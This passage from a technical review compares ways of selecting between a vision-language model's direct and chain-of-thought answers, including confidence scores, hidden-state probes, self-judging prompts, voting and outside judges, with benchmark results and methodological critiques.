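Corvid-o1 is also fast, taking 11.3 seconds per question on MathVista's 1,000 questions with a single GPU. For a fairer comparison, Jiang and colleagues also trained a version on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the model underlying two competing systems, LLaVA-o1 and LlamaV-o1. This version took 11.4 seconds and scored 61.5%, while LLaVA-o1 took 50.6 seconds and scored 56.1%, and LlamaV-o1 took 15.4 seconds and scored 54.4%. Both competitors are slowed by generating several candidate continuations as they reason and keeping the best ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of Corvid's speed advantage to its shorter reasoning. The timings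 don't isolate how much time selection adds, but it is probably little because the extra direct response is short.

### How much of the gain comes from the scores

The ablation has no random-choice control, but choosing at random would on average score midway between the two modes, at 47.1% for Corvid-base and 52.6% for Corvid-o1. Choosing by the model's own scores does 8.5 and 7.3 points better, respectively, so those scores help identify the right answer.

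Most of that information seems to come from C. When Jiang and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, Corvid-base's average rose from 48.6% with similarity alone to 55.6% at α = 0.7, then gradually fell. Similarity alone is only 1.5 points better than a coin toss and worse than always reasoning. Similarity still seems to help as a supplement to C, because the average falls when α goes above 0.7.

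The peak of 55.6% is also the headline average, so Jiang and colleagues appear to have chosen α on the benchmarks they report. Tuning on test questions makes results look better than they should, but here it probably added well under a percentage point, because they chose among only eleven values and the nine benchmarks contain more than 22,000 questions. Tuning also can't easily explain the gain for Corvid-o1, since the published sweep covers only Corvid-base.

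The MMStar row allows a stricter check, if all three scores come from the same runs. Selection can beat chain-of-thought only on questions where the direct answer alone is right, so those must make up at least 62.4 − 54.3 = 8.1% of the benchmark. Likewise, the chain-of-thought answer alone must be right on at least 62.4 − 54.1 = 8.3%. Together, at least 16.4% of MMStar's questions, or 246 of 1,500, are split questions.

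If exactly 16.4% of the questions are split, the highest possible accuracy is 62.4%, and the selector would have had to choose correctly on every split question to reach it. If more questions are split, the selector can make some mistakes and still reach 62.4%. By the accuracy formula in the first section, the fraction of split questions it gets right is 0.5 + 8.2/S, where S is the percentage of questions that are split.

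| Share of MMStar questions that are split | Split questions on which the selector is right |
|---|---|
| 16.4% (the minimum) | 100% |
| 28% (Zhang's figure for Molmo-7B-D) | 79% |
| 33% (Zhang's figure for Phi-3.5-Vision) | 75% |
| 50% (roughly what independent errors would give) | 66% |

Zhang's figures come from two-option questions about spatial relations, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, the selector must have been right on at least about two thirds of split questions, unless the two modes' errors overlapped less than chance would predict. That accuracy is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues' selector reached 74.8% on text problems.

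The calculation doesn't show why the selector did so well, and part of the gain may have come from filtering out sampling errors rather than from choosing between direct answers and reasoning. Jiang and colleagues ran Corvid-base at a temperature of 1.0, which means that it drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A model run this way sometimes draws an unlikely token that leads it to a wrong answer, and keeping the more probable of two responses removes some of these errors. Choosing between two chain-of-thought responses might therefore have produced part of the same gain. Corvid-o1 ran at 0.4, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and it gained less over chain-of-thought. That fits the explanation, though the two models were also trained differently.

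A control with equal computation would help settle this. It could use C to choose between two chain-of-thought responses, or take a vote among one chain-of-thought answer and several direct answers, which take little compute. The ablation includes neither control.

C also averages over very different text in the two modes. It may cover a single option letter in a direct response, but in a chain-of-thought response it covers the whole rationale, most of which is ordinary wording that is easy to predict. Suppose 99 of a rationale's 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.95, and the remaining one, the number that decides the answer, has a probability of 0.10. C is then 0.93, compared with 0.95 if the number also had a probability of 0.95. A direct answer with a probability of 0.60 would lose to this rationale, even though the rationale depends on something close to a guess. Welch and colleagues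 also found that written reasoning tends to make vision-language models overconfident.

The mismatch can also favor the direct answer. If a model words its explanations in varied ways, C may be fairly low even for a sound rationale, and a direct answer with a probability of 0.99 will be chosen over it even if that answer is wrong. Corvid's results show that the mismatch did not ruin selection for these two models at these temperatures. A model with longer rationales or more confident direct answers might need a different correction.

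### Thresholds for inflated confidence

Jang and colleagues avoid the mismatch in length by scoring only the final answer, which has the same short format with or without reasoning. Their method, C2R, replaces free-form reasoning with sub-questions. It needs no training and works in these steps:

1. The model answers the question directly. The confidence of this base answer is the lowest probability among its tokens.
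2. If that confidence is at least a threshold τ₁, the method returns the base answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, the model writes five sub-questions and answers each one.
4. The method forms four different pairs of sub-questions with their answers. The model answers the original question again with each pair in its prompt, and the most confident of the four results becomes the refined answer.
5. The method returns the refined answer only if its confidence exceeds the base answer's by at least a second threshold, τ₂.

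In one example, a vision-language model had to name the missing particle in a reaction that turns lithium-6 into lithium-7. Its base answer was an alpha particle, with a confidence of 0.54. For simplicity, the example uses each of five sub-questions separately. Two led to the same wrong answer, with confidences of 0.48 and 0.53. The other three led to the correct answer, a neutron, with confidences of 0.50, 0.97 and 0.91, so the method switched to the neutron. In another example, about a video of someone cleaning, the method kept the correct base answer because its confidence was 0.60 and no alternative got above 0.48.

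The second threshold is needed because sub-questions raise confidence even when they lead to wrong answers. Refined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than base answers, but their confidence was 0.11 higher. Returning the more confident answer helped only marginally. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on the extra information, even when that information is wrong.

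Part of the increase may arise because C2R picks the refined answer with the highest of four confidence scores. These scores are noisy, so the highest would be above their average even if sub-questions had no effect on confidence. With four independent scores whose standard deviation is 0.1, the highest would be about 0.1 above the mean, close to the increase that Jang and colleagues measured. The prompt for refined answers also repeats the base answer, which may encourage the model to give it again with more confidence. Whatever the cause, τ₂ acts as a fixed penalty on the refined answer.

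Jang and colleagues tested C2R on five models. The table shows accuracy on MMMU and on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos.

| Model | MMMU, direct | MMMU, C2R | EgoSchema, direct | EgoSchema, C2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 51.9 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.1 | 47.4 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.1 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
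| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 78.2 |

Every model improves, but the MMMU gains are only 1.0 to 2.3 points, or about 9 to 21 of the 900 questions in the validation set. The selection step makes the sub-questions useful. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B used all five sub-questions every time, without choosing, its MMMU accuracy fell to 47.6%.

Several details make the image results weaker than they look. Jang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on validation sets and also report MMMU accuracy on the validation set, so some of the gain may come from tuning. With fixed thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1, they lost at most 0.3 points on three benchmarks. However, the MMMU figures in that check match those for StrategyQA, a text-only set, so the check probably doesn't test still images. Their significance test is also hard to interpret. Its published formula counts the resampled test sets where the gain is at least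 as large as the original gain, which would be about half of them for almost any gain.

A further doubt is that, for two of the three models tested, C2R's gain on MMMU may come mostly from better use of the text. When Jang and colleagues withheld the images, C2R still added 2.1 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, compared with 1.7 points with them. Gemma-3-4B gained 1.9 points without images and 2.0 with them. Only LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gain clearly depended on the images, at 0.2 points without them and 2.3 with them.

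C2R also compares the minimum token probability with Corvid's C as a confidence score. On MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.9% with the minimum and 50.7% with C, the latter only half a point above its direct answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 47.4% with either. The minimum did at least as well as C on all five benchmarks for both models, perhaps because a single low-probability token sets the minimum but barely changes a mean.

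The thresholds themselves may matter less. Jang and colleagues also tried dropping τ₂, rescaling the base and refined confidences to the same mean and spread, and returning the answer with the higher value. This gave 51.4% on MMMU, keeping most of the improvement. Both the thresholds and the rescaling correct for average inflation in confidence, but neither can detect when sub-questions have inflated it unusually strongly on a particular question.

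C2R saves compute because it often stops early. On MMLU, a large text-only exam, it stopped at the base answer for about 68% of questions. Overall, it used 5.7 times as much compute as answering directly, compared with 7.2 times for a single chain of thought and 35.7 times for a vote among five chains. On MMMU, a five-chain vote matched C2R's 51.9% accuracy, while a vote among forty reached 56.6%. Voting is therefore the better choice when there is enough compute for many more samples.

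### Reading the model's internal state

Token probabilities look weaker in a more recent test. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which can either answer directly or think at length with the same weights. They had three sizes of Qwen3.5 give several direct answers to each of the 3,040 problems in MathVision, and weighted each answer's vote by its token-likelihood confidence. The weighting improved on an ordinary majority vote by at most 0.6 points.

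Their explanation is that a short answer stays fluent and confident even when the model has misread the picture. If the model reads a 6 as an 8, the rest of its calculation may still be perfectly predictable. This would also be a problem for Corvid's C, although the experiment ranked direct answers only against one another, not against thinking answers.

Tan and colleagues got a stronger signal from the model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes internally at each token. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers and seven token-confidence features and converts it into a probability that the answer is right. For Qwen3.5-2B, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time.

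The full method, YOTO, adds up these probabilities as votes. The model produces up to four direct answers, and if the total for one of them reaches 2, the method returns it. If none does, the model generates one chain of thought while another probe keeps estimating its chance of success. If the estimate falls below 0.118, the method abandons the chain and collects up to four more direct answers. A finished chain adds 1 to its answer's total.

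| MathVision accuracy | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 14.0% | 40.1% | 68.3% |
| One direct answer | 23.1% | 46.4% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote of eight direct answers | 27.7% | 54.5% | 71.3% |
| YOTO with equal votes instead of the answer probe | 26.5% | 52.5% | 70.6% |
| YOTO without thinking | 29.0% | 55.4% | 72.3% |
| YOTO | 30.7% | 57.3% | 73.7% |

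The answer probe adds 3.1 to 4.8 points, several times what token confidence added to majority voting. Tan and colleagues also compare methods at equal computation, which Corvid does not do. Qwen3.5-2B reached 40.1% when it always thought, while a lower-compute setting of YOTO reached 53.0% with no more tokens.

Corvid's S also comes from internal representations, yet it barely beat chance. The probe may do better because it learned from graded answers which internal patterns go with being right, whereas S is a fixed formula. But the probe then loses one advantage of the approach, which is not needing graded examples. Tan and colleagues never let the probe score a MathVision problem it had trained on, and then applied it unchanged to five other benchmarks. Averaged over those five, YOTO beat the eight-answer vote by 3.6 points for the 4B model but by only 0.6 and 0.2 points for the 0.8B and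 2B models. Some of what the probe learned may therefore be specific to MathVision.

On Qwen3.5, thinking adds only 1.4 to 1.9 points to YOTO, so most of YOTO's gain comes from weighing direct answers against one another. Thinking adds 11.4 points on InternVL3.5-4B, a hybrid model whose thinking is much better than its direct answers. But YOTO never scores a finished thought the way it scores a direct answer. It gives every finished thought a fixed weight of 1, whether the thought ends in a right or wrong answer, and that weight is more than any single direct answer can contribute.

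## The case for asking the model in words which answer is right

A selector based on token probabilities or hidden states has to give each answer a numerical score, and the two scores may not be comparable. Asking the model in words which answer is right avoids this step, because the model reads both answers and compares them directly. The model can also use the content of the reasoning. For example, Gemma-3-4b wrote that a giraffe was above a bird, then answered that the bird was above the giraffe. That answer may have had a high probability, but reading it alongside the reasoning reveals the contradiction.

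The method also needs no graded examples and no access to token probabilities, so it works with any model that accepts images and text.

### The procedure

1. Collect both answers, using instructions that differ only in whether they ask for reasoning. Osaka and colleagues asked for up to 120 words of step-by-step reasoning in one mode and for the final answer alone in the other. Both prompts required a last line with the word "Answer:" and one letter or number, so a program could read both replies in the same way.
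2. If the two answers match, return that answer and stop.
3. Decide whether to show the reasoning behind the chain-of-thought answer.
4. Put the image, the question and both answers into a new prompt, in random order and with neutral labels.
5. Ask for a choice in a fixed format.
6. Ask again with the order swapped, because models often favour an answer for its position.
7. If both verdicts pick the same answer, return it. Otherwise, apply a rule chosen in advance.

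A short prompt for steps 4 and 5 might read:

> Question about the image: {question}
> Answer 1: {answer}. Reasoning: {text, or "none given"}
> Answer 2: {answer}. Reasoning: {text, or "none given"}
> These answers disagree, so at most one is right. Check each against the image. A missing explanation does not make an answer wrong. Finish with the number of the answer you would keep.

The rule for conflicting verdicts can matter a good deal. Suppose there are 100 split questions and the chain-of-thought answer is right on 60 of them. The two verdicts agree on 70 questions, and 56 of those choices are right. On the other 30, always returning the chain-of-thought answer would be right about 18 times, for a total of 74, while a coin toss would be right about 15 times, for a total of 71. Another option is to ask the model several more times, with the answers in random order, and take a vote, which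 takes more compute.

### Whether to show the reasoning

Reasoning gives the judge something to check, but it can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured both effects in text-only models in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They gave the judges a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that led to it, and asked whether the answer was correct.

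Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and was right only 23.2% of the time. When it judged these answers itself, it accepted about half of the wrong ones without seeing the reasoning and 86% when it saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it. But with the reasoning it also became too strict, rejecting 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more answers.

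Telling a model that it was judging its own work made little difference. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them as if they came from elsewhere.

Choosing between a direct answer and a chain-of-thought answer raises another problem, because only the second comes with reasoning. If reasoning makes a weak judge more willing to accept any answer, showing it will bias the judge toward the chain-of-thought answer, whether or not that answer is right. A strict judge might instead reject a right answer because of a minor slip in its explanation. Hiding the reasoning removes this difference between the answers, but then the judge has to work the question out again from the image. Tu and colleagues did not test images, and they had the judges give their verdicts without reasoning first, so it's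 hard to say whether showing or hiding the reasoning is better for a vision-language model.

### Choosing between a chain of thought and a program

The best-known precedent is the 2023 work by Zhao and colleagues, in which a model chose between a chain of thought and a Python program. An interpreter ran the program, and the model chose only when the two results differed. The models tested were text-only and are now far out of date.

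The prompt labelled the solutions A and B and began with a few worked examples, usually five or eight. Zhao and colleagues deliberately put a mistake into one solution in each example. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The chain of thought correctly subtracts 15 from 23, but the program adds five and three instead of multiplying them. The example ends with the letter of the right solution and a sentence identifying the mistake in the other. For most models, the prompt left out the number the program returned, so the model had to judge the program by its code.

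Leaving out the explanations lowered ChatGPT's success on split problems from 60.4% to 55.9% and GPT-4's from 72.6% to 69.9%, and made almost no difference for Codex. Because the model wrote its explanation after making its choice, any benefit must have come from the explanations in the worked examples. The model's own explanations also don't reliably show why it chose as it did. In one problem, a count of 48 people is 20% too high, so the true number is 48/1.2 = 40. ChatGPT rightly preferred the program that did this division, but it criticized the other solution for rounding, when that solution's real mistake was subtracting 20% of 48.

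Zhao and colleagues also worked out when a selector improves on the better method. Call the better method overall m₁ and the other m₂. For a question x, let R(x) be the probability that m₂ is right minus the probability that m₁ is right, and let s(x) be the probability that the selector picks m₂. Their result is equivalent to

gain over m₁ = average of s(x) × R(x) over all questions.

Choosing the direct answer raises expected accuracy only on questions where it is more likely to be right than the chain-of-thought answer. Suppose chain-of-thought is better overall, but the direct answer is 40 points more likely to be right on 20% of questions and 20 points less likely on the other 80%. If the selector picks the direct answer with probability a on the first group and b on the second, the gain over always using chain-of-thought is 0.2 × 0.4 × a − 0.8 × 0.2 × b = 0.08a − 0.16b. To improve accuracy,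 the selector must therefore pick the direct answer more than twice as often on the first group as on the second. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, accuracy rises by 2.4 points.

The formula also favours pairing methods that fail on different questions, since R(x) is close to zero everywhere if the two methods are nearly the same. GPT-4 gained 1.0 point on the GSM8K school maths problems from choosing between a chain of thought and a program, but only 0.1 from choosing between two styles of chain of thought.

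The table shows the accuracy of the better single method, followed by the accuracy with selection. The first seven sets contain arithmetic problems, and the last contains questions about dates.

| Test set | Codex | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 → 74.7 | 80.8 → 82.6 | 94.6 → 95.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 → 82.2 | 83.0 → 84.3 | 92.2 → 93.7 |
| ASDIV | 80.2 → 81.6 | 89.3 → 89.4 | 92.7 → 93.5 |
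| SingleOP | 95.4 → 96.3 | 94.8 → 94.8 | 97.2 → 97.3 |
| SingleEQ | 96.5 → 96.9 | 97.6 → 97.8 | 98.8 → 98.6 |
| AddSub | 91.9 → 91.6 | 90.4 → 90.6 | 94.9 → 95.7 |
| MultiArith | 99.7 → 99.7 | 98.7 → 98.7 | 98.5 → 99.0 |
| Date Understanding | 77.5 → 79.4 | 69.1 → 70.2 | 90.0 → 90.5 |

Selection beat the better of the two methods in 19 of the 24 comparisons, tied it in three and lost in two. The average gain was 1.3 points for Codex and 0.6 for each of the other two models. Selection also raised Llama 2's accuracy on 600 GSM8K problems, from 15.0% to 16.2% for the 7B model and from 33.3% to 35.3% for the 13B model, gains of only about 7 and 12 problems.

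Codex gained accuracy by rarely switching from the program to the chain of thought. On GSM8K, only the chain of thought was right on 10.0% of problems, and only the program was right on 17.1%. Codex chose the chain of thought on 17.3% of these split problems, or about 4.7% of all problems. The published figures imply that this choice was right on about 3.9% of all problems and wrong on about 0.8%. Codex therefore missed most of the problems that only the chain of thought solved, but it almost never rejected a correct program.

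Some of that caution came from the order of the options, because Codex tended to pick the first one, which was the program. With the order reversed, it scored 69.9%, below the program alone. The GSM8K figures in the table use the better order for each model. In the other order, the gain falls to 0.8 points for ChatGPT and 0.5 for GPT-4.

Zhao and colleagues also compared selection with self-consistency, which samples several solutions and returns the most common answer. In the combined method, the model generates and selects several times, then takes a vote among the selected answers. These are the results for ChatGPT on GSM8K:

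| Method | Rounds | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among chains of thought | 15 | $34 | 87.4% |
| Selection, then vote | 5 | $29 | 88.2% |
| Vote among chains of thought | 40 | $90 | 88.3% |
| Selection, then vote | 15 | $88 | 89.2% |
| Vote among chains of thought | 80 | $180 | 88.2% |
| Selection, then vote | 20 | $117 | 89.5% |

With similar compute, selection scores about one point higher than a vote among chains of thought, and it keeps improving after the vote levels off. However, the comparison doesn't include a vote that pools chains of thought and programs without selection. Some of the gain could come from combining two methods that make different mistakes, so the table can't show how much the model's choices contributed.

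Another difference from the image case is that both solutions in the precedent showed their working, so the model could look for a mistake in either one. With an image, the direct answer may be a single word, so the model can look for mistakes in the chain of thought but has to go back to the image to confirm the direct answer.

### Side by side or one at a time

A selector can also have the model grade each answer separately instead of choosing between them. Welch and colleagues measured self-reported confidence this way, showing the model one of its earlier answers and asking how certain it was. Separate grades avoid order effects, and two low grades can warn that both answers are wrong. But a lenient model may accept both answers, which leaves no basis for choosing. If the model is given both answers together, it can identify the conflict and what to check, so when the answers to a counting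 question are seven and nine, it should count again.

The best comparison of the two approaches comes from later work on text. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, choose among 64 of its own solutions to each of 256 competition mathematics problems. In one condition, the model judged whether each solution was correct, and in the other, it compared up to 16 solutions at a time and then compared the winners in a final round. It reasoned at length before each verdict and had no worked examples.

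| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among 64 solutions | 68.4% |
| Grading each solution alone | 69.1% |
| Choosing side by side | 72.1% |
| Choosing side by side eight times, then voting | 73.4% |
| Ceiling | 85.2% |

Having the model compare solutions side by side beat having it grade each one separately by three points, or about eight problems. Comparing only two solutions at a time worked equally well, but took six rounds to narrow 64 solutions to one. Even the best version recovered only about 30% of the gap between the majority vote and the ceiling.

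Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether the computation would be better used to generate more solutions. They compared a vote among 2N solutions with N solutions followed by N rounds of choosing. For QwQ-32B, choosing scored higher at every N tested, by 3.1 points with N = 4 and 3.9 with N = 16. For the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, it scored 2.7 points higher with N = 16 but 0.4 points lower, about one problem, with N = 4. A choice between two answers is closer to the N = 4 setting, so the larger gains with N = 16 may not carry over.

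Small models may need training to choose the right answer. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to select among its solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The mathematics training used problems that the model usually failed, and each prompt included at least one correct solution, but at most half were correct. The trained selector beat both a prompted selector and majority voting.

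In vision-language work, *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (2025) also argues for comparing explanations in pairs, on the grounds that scoring them separately does not capture which of two is better. Its judge had the correct answer in the prompt, so it could rank the explanations without having to work out which answer was right.

### An early failure on images

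*How (not) to ensemble LVLMs for VQA* (Alazraki, Castrejon et al., 2023) had much less success choosing among answers about images. It used Encyclopedic-VQA, a set of questions about details such as a bird's habitat or a castle's date. The answers came from nine systems, made by giving three models either no extra text, a caption of the image, or a Wikipedia section found through a Google Lens image search. The best system was right on 48.8% of questions, and a perfect selector would have been right on 67.0%.

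| Way of choosing | Best single system | With the choice | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among nine systems | 48.8% | 45.3% | 67.0% |
| Highest token-likelihood confidence, three systems | 49.4% | 49.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained weighting of the three confidence scores | 49.4% | 50.6% | 57.5% |
| Evaluator picks from a list of answers | 48.8% | 43.0% at most | 67.0% |
| Evaluator checks six systems in turn | 48.8% | 53.4% | 65.8% |

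The two confidence rows are based on 1,000 questions, while the evaluator's attempts to pick from a list were tested in small trials, mostly of 100 questions. Voting probably failed because seven of the nine systems were right less than 30% of the time and could outvote the good ones. Calibrating the confidence scores better did not improve selection.

Alazraki and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in their answers, but the results were so poor that they did not build a selector from them. In a test of 100 questions, PaLM was right on 56% of the answers it rated very confident and 67% of those it rated confident. The ratings often depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the answer. PaLI rated anywhere from 17% to 65% of its answers as confident, depending on that wording.

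The external evaluator was a larger language model, PaLM 2-L-IT. When it had to pick the best answer from a list, it did worse than the best system alone. It received only text, so it could not check an answer against the picture. It did better when it checked the systems one after another. For those with a Wikipedia section, it checked whether the search had found the right type of thing and whether the page supported the answer. If either check failed, it moved on to the next system.

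That procedure reached 53.4%, a gain of 4.6 points, but little of that gain came from judging answers. Most rejections happened because the image search had found nothing. A simple rule that used the Wikipedia system when the search found something, and the caption system otherwise, reached 52.4%. The evaluator scored 52.7% when it answered the questions with the same Wikipedia sections. The fair measure of its judging is therefore the procedure's 0.7-point gain over the evaluator's own answers.

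These results don't rule out self-selection. The evaluator chose among many answers from mostly weak systems without seeing the image, whereas a vision-language model would see the image and choose between two of its own answers.

### Tests with a model's own answers about images

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate this choice by showing a vision-language model its own direct answer and its own chain-of-thought answer and asking it to pick one. Such a test would report success on split questions and compare it with always using the better mode and with choosing by token-likelihood confidence on the same pairs of answers. When Tan and colleagues combined the two modes in November 2026, they compared their method with 11 others based on voting, routing or stopping early, none of which asks the model to choose.

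The closest work is *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 40,000 examples of an image, a question and two responses. The model reasoned about which response was better and earned a reward when its verdict matched the recorded preference. It could also call a tie, which a selector would have to treat as no verdict. At test time, the trained model generated up to 128 answers to each question and then judged them itself. Wang and colleagues report that this self-critique gave an average improvement of 13.8% on five benchmarks.

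That is good evidence that one vision-language model can both write answers and choose usefully among them. It is weaker evidence that the model can choose between a direct answer and a chain-of-thought answer, because all the candidates came from reasoning, and 128 candidates leave much more room for improvement than two.

The training may also have been essential. On VLRewardBench, which tests whether a model can tell better responses about images from worse ones, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.7%, about chance. After training, it scored 61.5%. On MM-RLHF, a similar test, its score rose less, from 71.8% to 74.7%. Both tests use responses from other models and are scored on human or machine preferences as well as correctness, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would choose between its own two answers.

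Evidence from other work on images is mixed. *Chart-CoCa* (2025) fine-tunes a model to read several of its own answers about a chart and then write a final one. The final answer can differ from all the candidates, so the model is revising rather than selecting. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models that verified their own answers did worse than a majority vote.

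## The case for counting agreement or using an outside judge

A model that misreads an image may misread it again when it judges its own answers. One way around this is to generate more answers and count how many agree. Another is to have a different model check the answers.

### Voting among repeated samples

The standard way of counting is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for text-only models:

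1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample several responses, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

If five samples give 18, 18, 26, 18 and 14, the method returns 18. The idea is that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. With 40 samples per question, the method raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on the GSM8K school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

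Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the response's token-likelihood confidence, calculated the same way as Corvid's C. This scored 74.1%, no better than equal votes, because the model gave all its responses nearly the same value. When they ignored the number of votes and returned the answer with the highest average C, accuracy fell to 22.1%. The drop shows how much of the information was in the counts, but it doesn't directly test Corvid's approach. Corvid compares just two answers, whereas forty samples often include many wrong answers that occur only once, and any of them can happen to have the highest average.

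Voting also works on images. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods from text models transfer well to vision-language models, especially small ones, and do better than methods designed for images. However, *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* points out that although each sample uses the image, the final step only counts the extracted answers, without using the image again.

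### Why two answers cannot settle a disagreement

One direct answer and one chain-of-thought answer make two votes, so any disagreement is a tie. In Zhang's test of Molmo-7B-D on two-option questions, the two answers agreed on 2,056 of 2,850 questions, and the shared answer was right 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the better mode was right only 53% of the time. Disagreement therefore helps identify questions that need more work, but it doesn't show which answer is right. It also misses questions on which both modes give the same wrong answer.

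A third sample breaks the tie, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose the direct and chain-of-thought answers differ on 100 two-option questions, the chain-of-thought answer is right on 60 of them, and a second chain of thought breaks each tie. If the second chain repeats the first chain's right answers 90% of the time and its wrong answers 60% of the time, the vote is right on 54 + 16 = 70 questions. If it repeats both 80% of the time, the vote is right on only 48 + 8 = 56, which is worse than always using the first chain. The extra sample helps only if the second chain changes wrong answers much more often than right ones.

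### Comparing a direct answer with answers from sub-questions

Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, used disagreement to decide whether to trust a direct answer. Their method, DeCC, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model answers the question directly.
2. Another model, InternVL-1.5, breaks the question into sub-questions, usually four to six.
3. The first model answers the sub-questions.
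4. The first model then answers the original question again by reasoning from its sub-answers. A text-only language model does the same without seeing the image.
5. DeCC marks the direct answer as reliable if the reasoned answer matches it.

Step 5 can use either model's reasoned answer, or both. If one matches the direct answer and the other doesn't, DeCC asks a second round of sub-questions. If neither model changes its position, DeCC follows the text-only model, because the vision-language model may be biased toward its first answer. In one example, the vision-language model correctly identified some birds as geese in a sub-answer, but then repeated its original wrong answer. The text-only model used that information to reach a different answer, so DeCC marked the direct answer as unreliable.

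The table shows how often each method judged a direct answer wrongly, either by trusting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The figures are averages over six test sets, including A-OKVQA, MMMU and MathVista. The first row follows from the models' accuracy.

| Wrong verdicts | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Idefics2-8B | InternVL-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting every answer | 50.1% | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| Self-reported confidence, as a percentage | 50.1% | 42.8% | 37.4% |
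| Token-likelihood confidence | 37.4% | 35.6% | 27.6% |
| Agreement across rewordings of the question | 34.3% | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| DeCC, the model's own reasoned answer | 36.7% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| DeCC, the text-only model's reasoned answer | 32.4% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
| DeCC, both, with a second round if needed | 31.4% | 30.5% | 29.1% |

Comparing the direct answer with the model's own reasoned answer beat token-likelihood confidence for all three models, even though Yang and colleagues tuned the confidence thresholds on the same test sets. The difference was only 0.8 points for InternVL-1.5, though. Self-reported confidence did no better than trusting every answer. The text-only model helped the weakest model most and made the verdicts worse for the strongest, so the best version of DeCC depends on the model.

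DeCC is slow. With Idefics2-8B, the version that uses both models took 6.9 seconds per question on VCR, a set of questions about everyday scenes, compared with 0.22 seconds for a direct answer. And when DeCC rejects the direct answer, the reasoned answer can also be wrong. In another VCR example, the answers conflicted and all of them were wrong.

In *ViFP*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to look for right answers that a model had reached by faulty reasoning. In their example, a model works out the time of day from the sun, a building and its shadows. It follows the same reasoning steps twice but concludes "afternoon" once and "noon" the other time. Someone who saw only the right answer might have accepted the reasoning.

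ViFP sorts questions into 11 types and gives each type a fixed series of two to four sub-questions. For questions about time, the model first looks for an object that indicates the time, then lists the relevant objects and describes them. During tuning on A-OKVQA, ViFP collects the questions that the model gets right when answering directly but wrong when using the sub-questions. If the reasoning was the same, ViFP classifies the reasoning behind the direct answer as faulty. If the reasoning differed, it rewrites the sub-questions to follow the direct answer's reasoning, and classifies that reasoning as faulty if the answer is still wrong. It then uses these cases to improve the sub-questions.

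This classification is debatable, because in every such case the direct answer was right and the later one wrong. The error may come from the later attempt, and a model that samples its tokens can reach different answers from the same steps by chance.

| Accuracy | A-OKVQA, direct | A-OKVQA, ViFP | OK-VQA, direct | OK-VQA, ViFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 90.7% | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 86.6% | 92.0% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
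| Grok-4 | 78.1% | 80.0% | 42.3% | 48.2% |

Gemini lost on OK-VQA at least partly because the benchmark requires free-text answers and Gemini's were often too specific. For example, it identified a plane as a Boeing 737-800 when the expected answer was "commercial".

These gains come from better sub-questions, not from choosing between two answers. ViFP needs the correct answers to find its cases, so it can't pick an answer to a new question this way. But the counts show that a selector could add little. With the final sub-questions, the direct answer alone was right on 19 A-OKVQA questions for GPT-4o and 36 for Gemini. If these counts come from the 1,145 validation questions, perfect selection would add 1.7 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, respectively.

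### A second model as judge

*Improving VQA Reliability* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DAVR, a system that combines the answering model's internal signals with another model's verdicts. DAVR won the 2025 Reliable VQA Challenge, in which systems answer questions about images and abstain when unsure.

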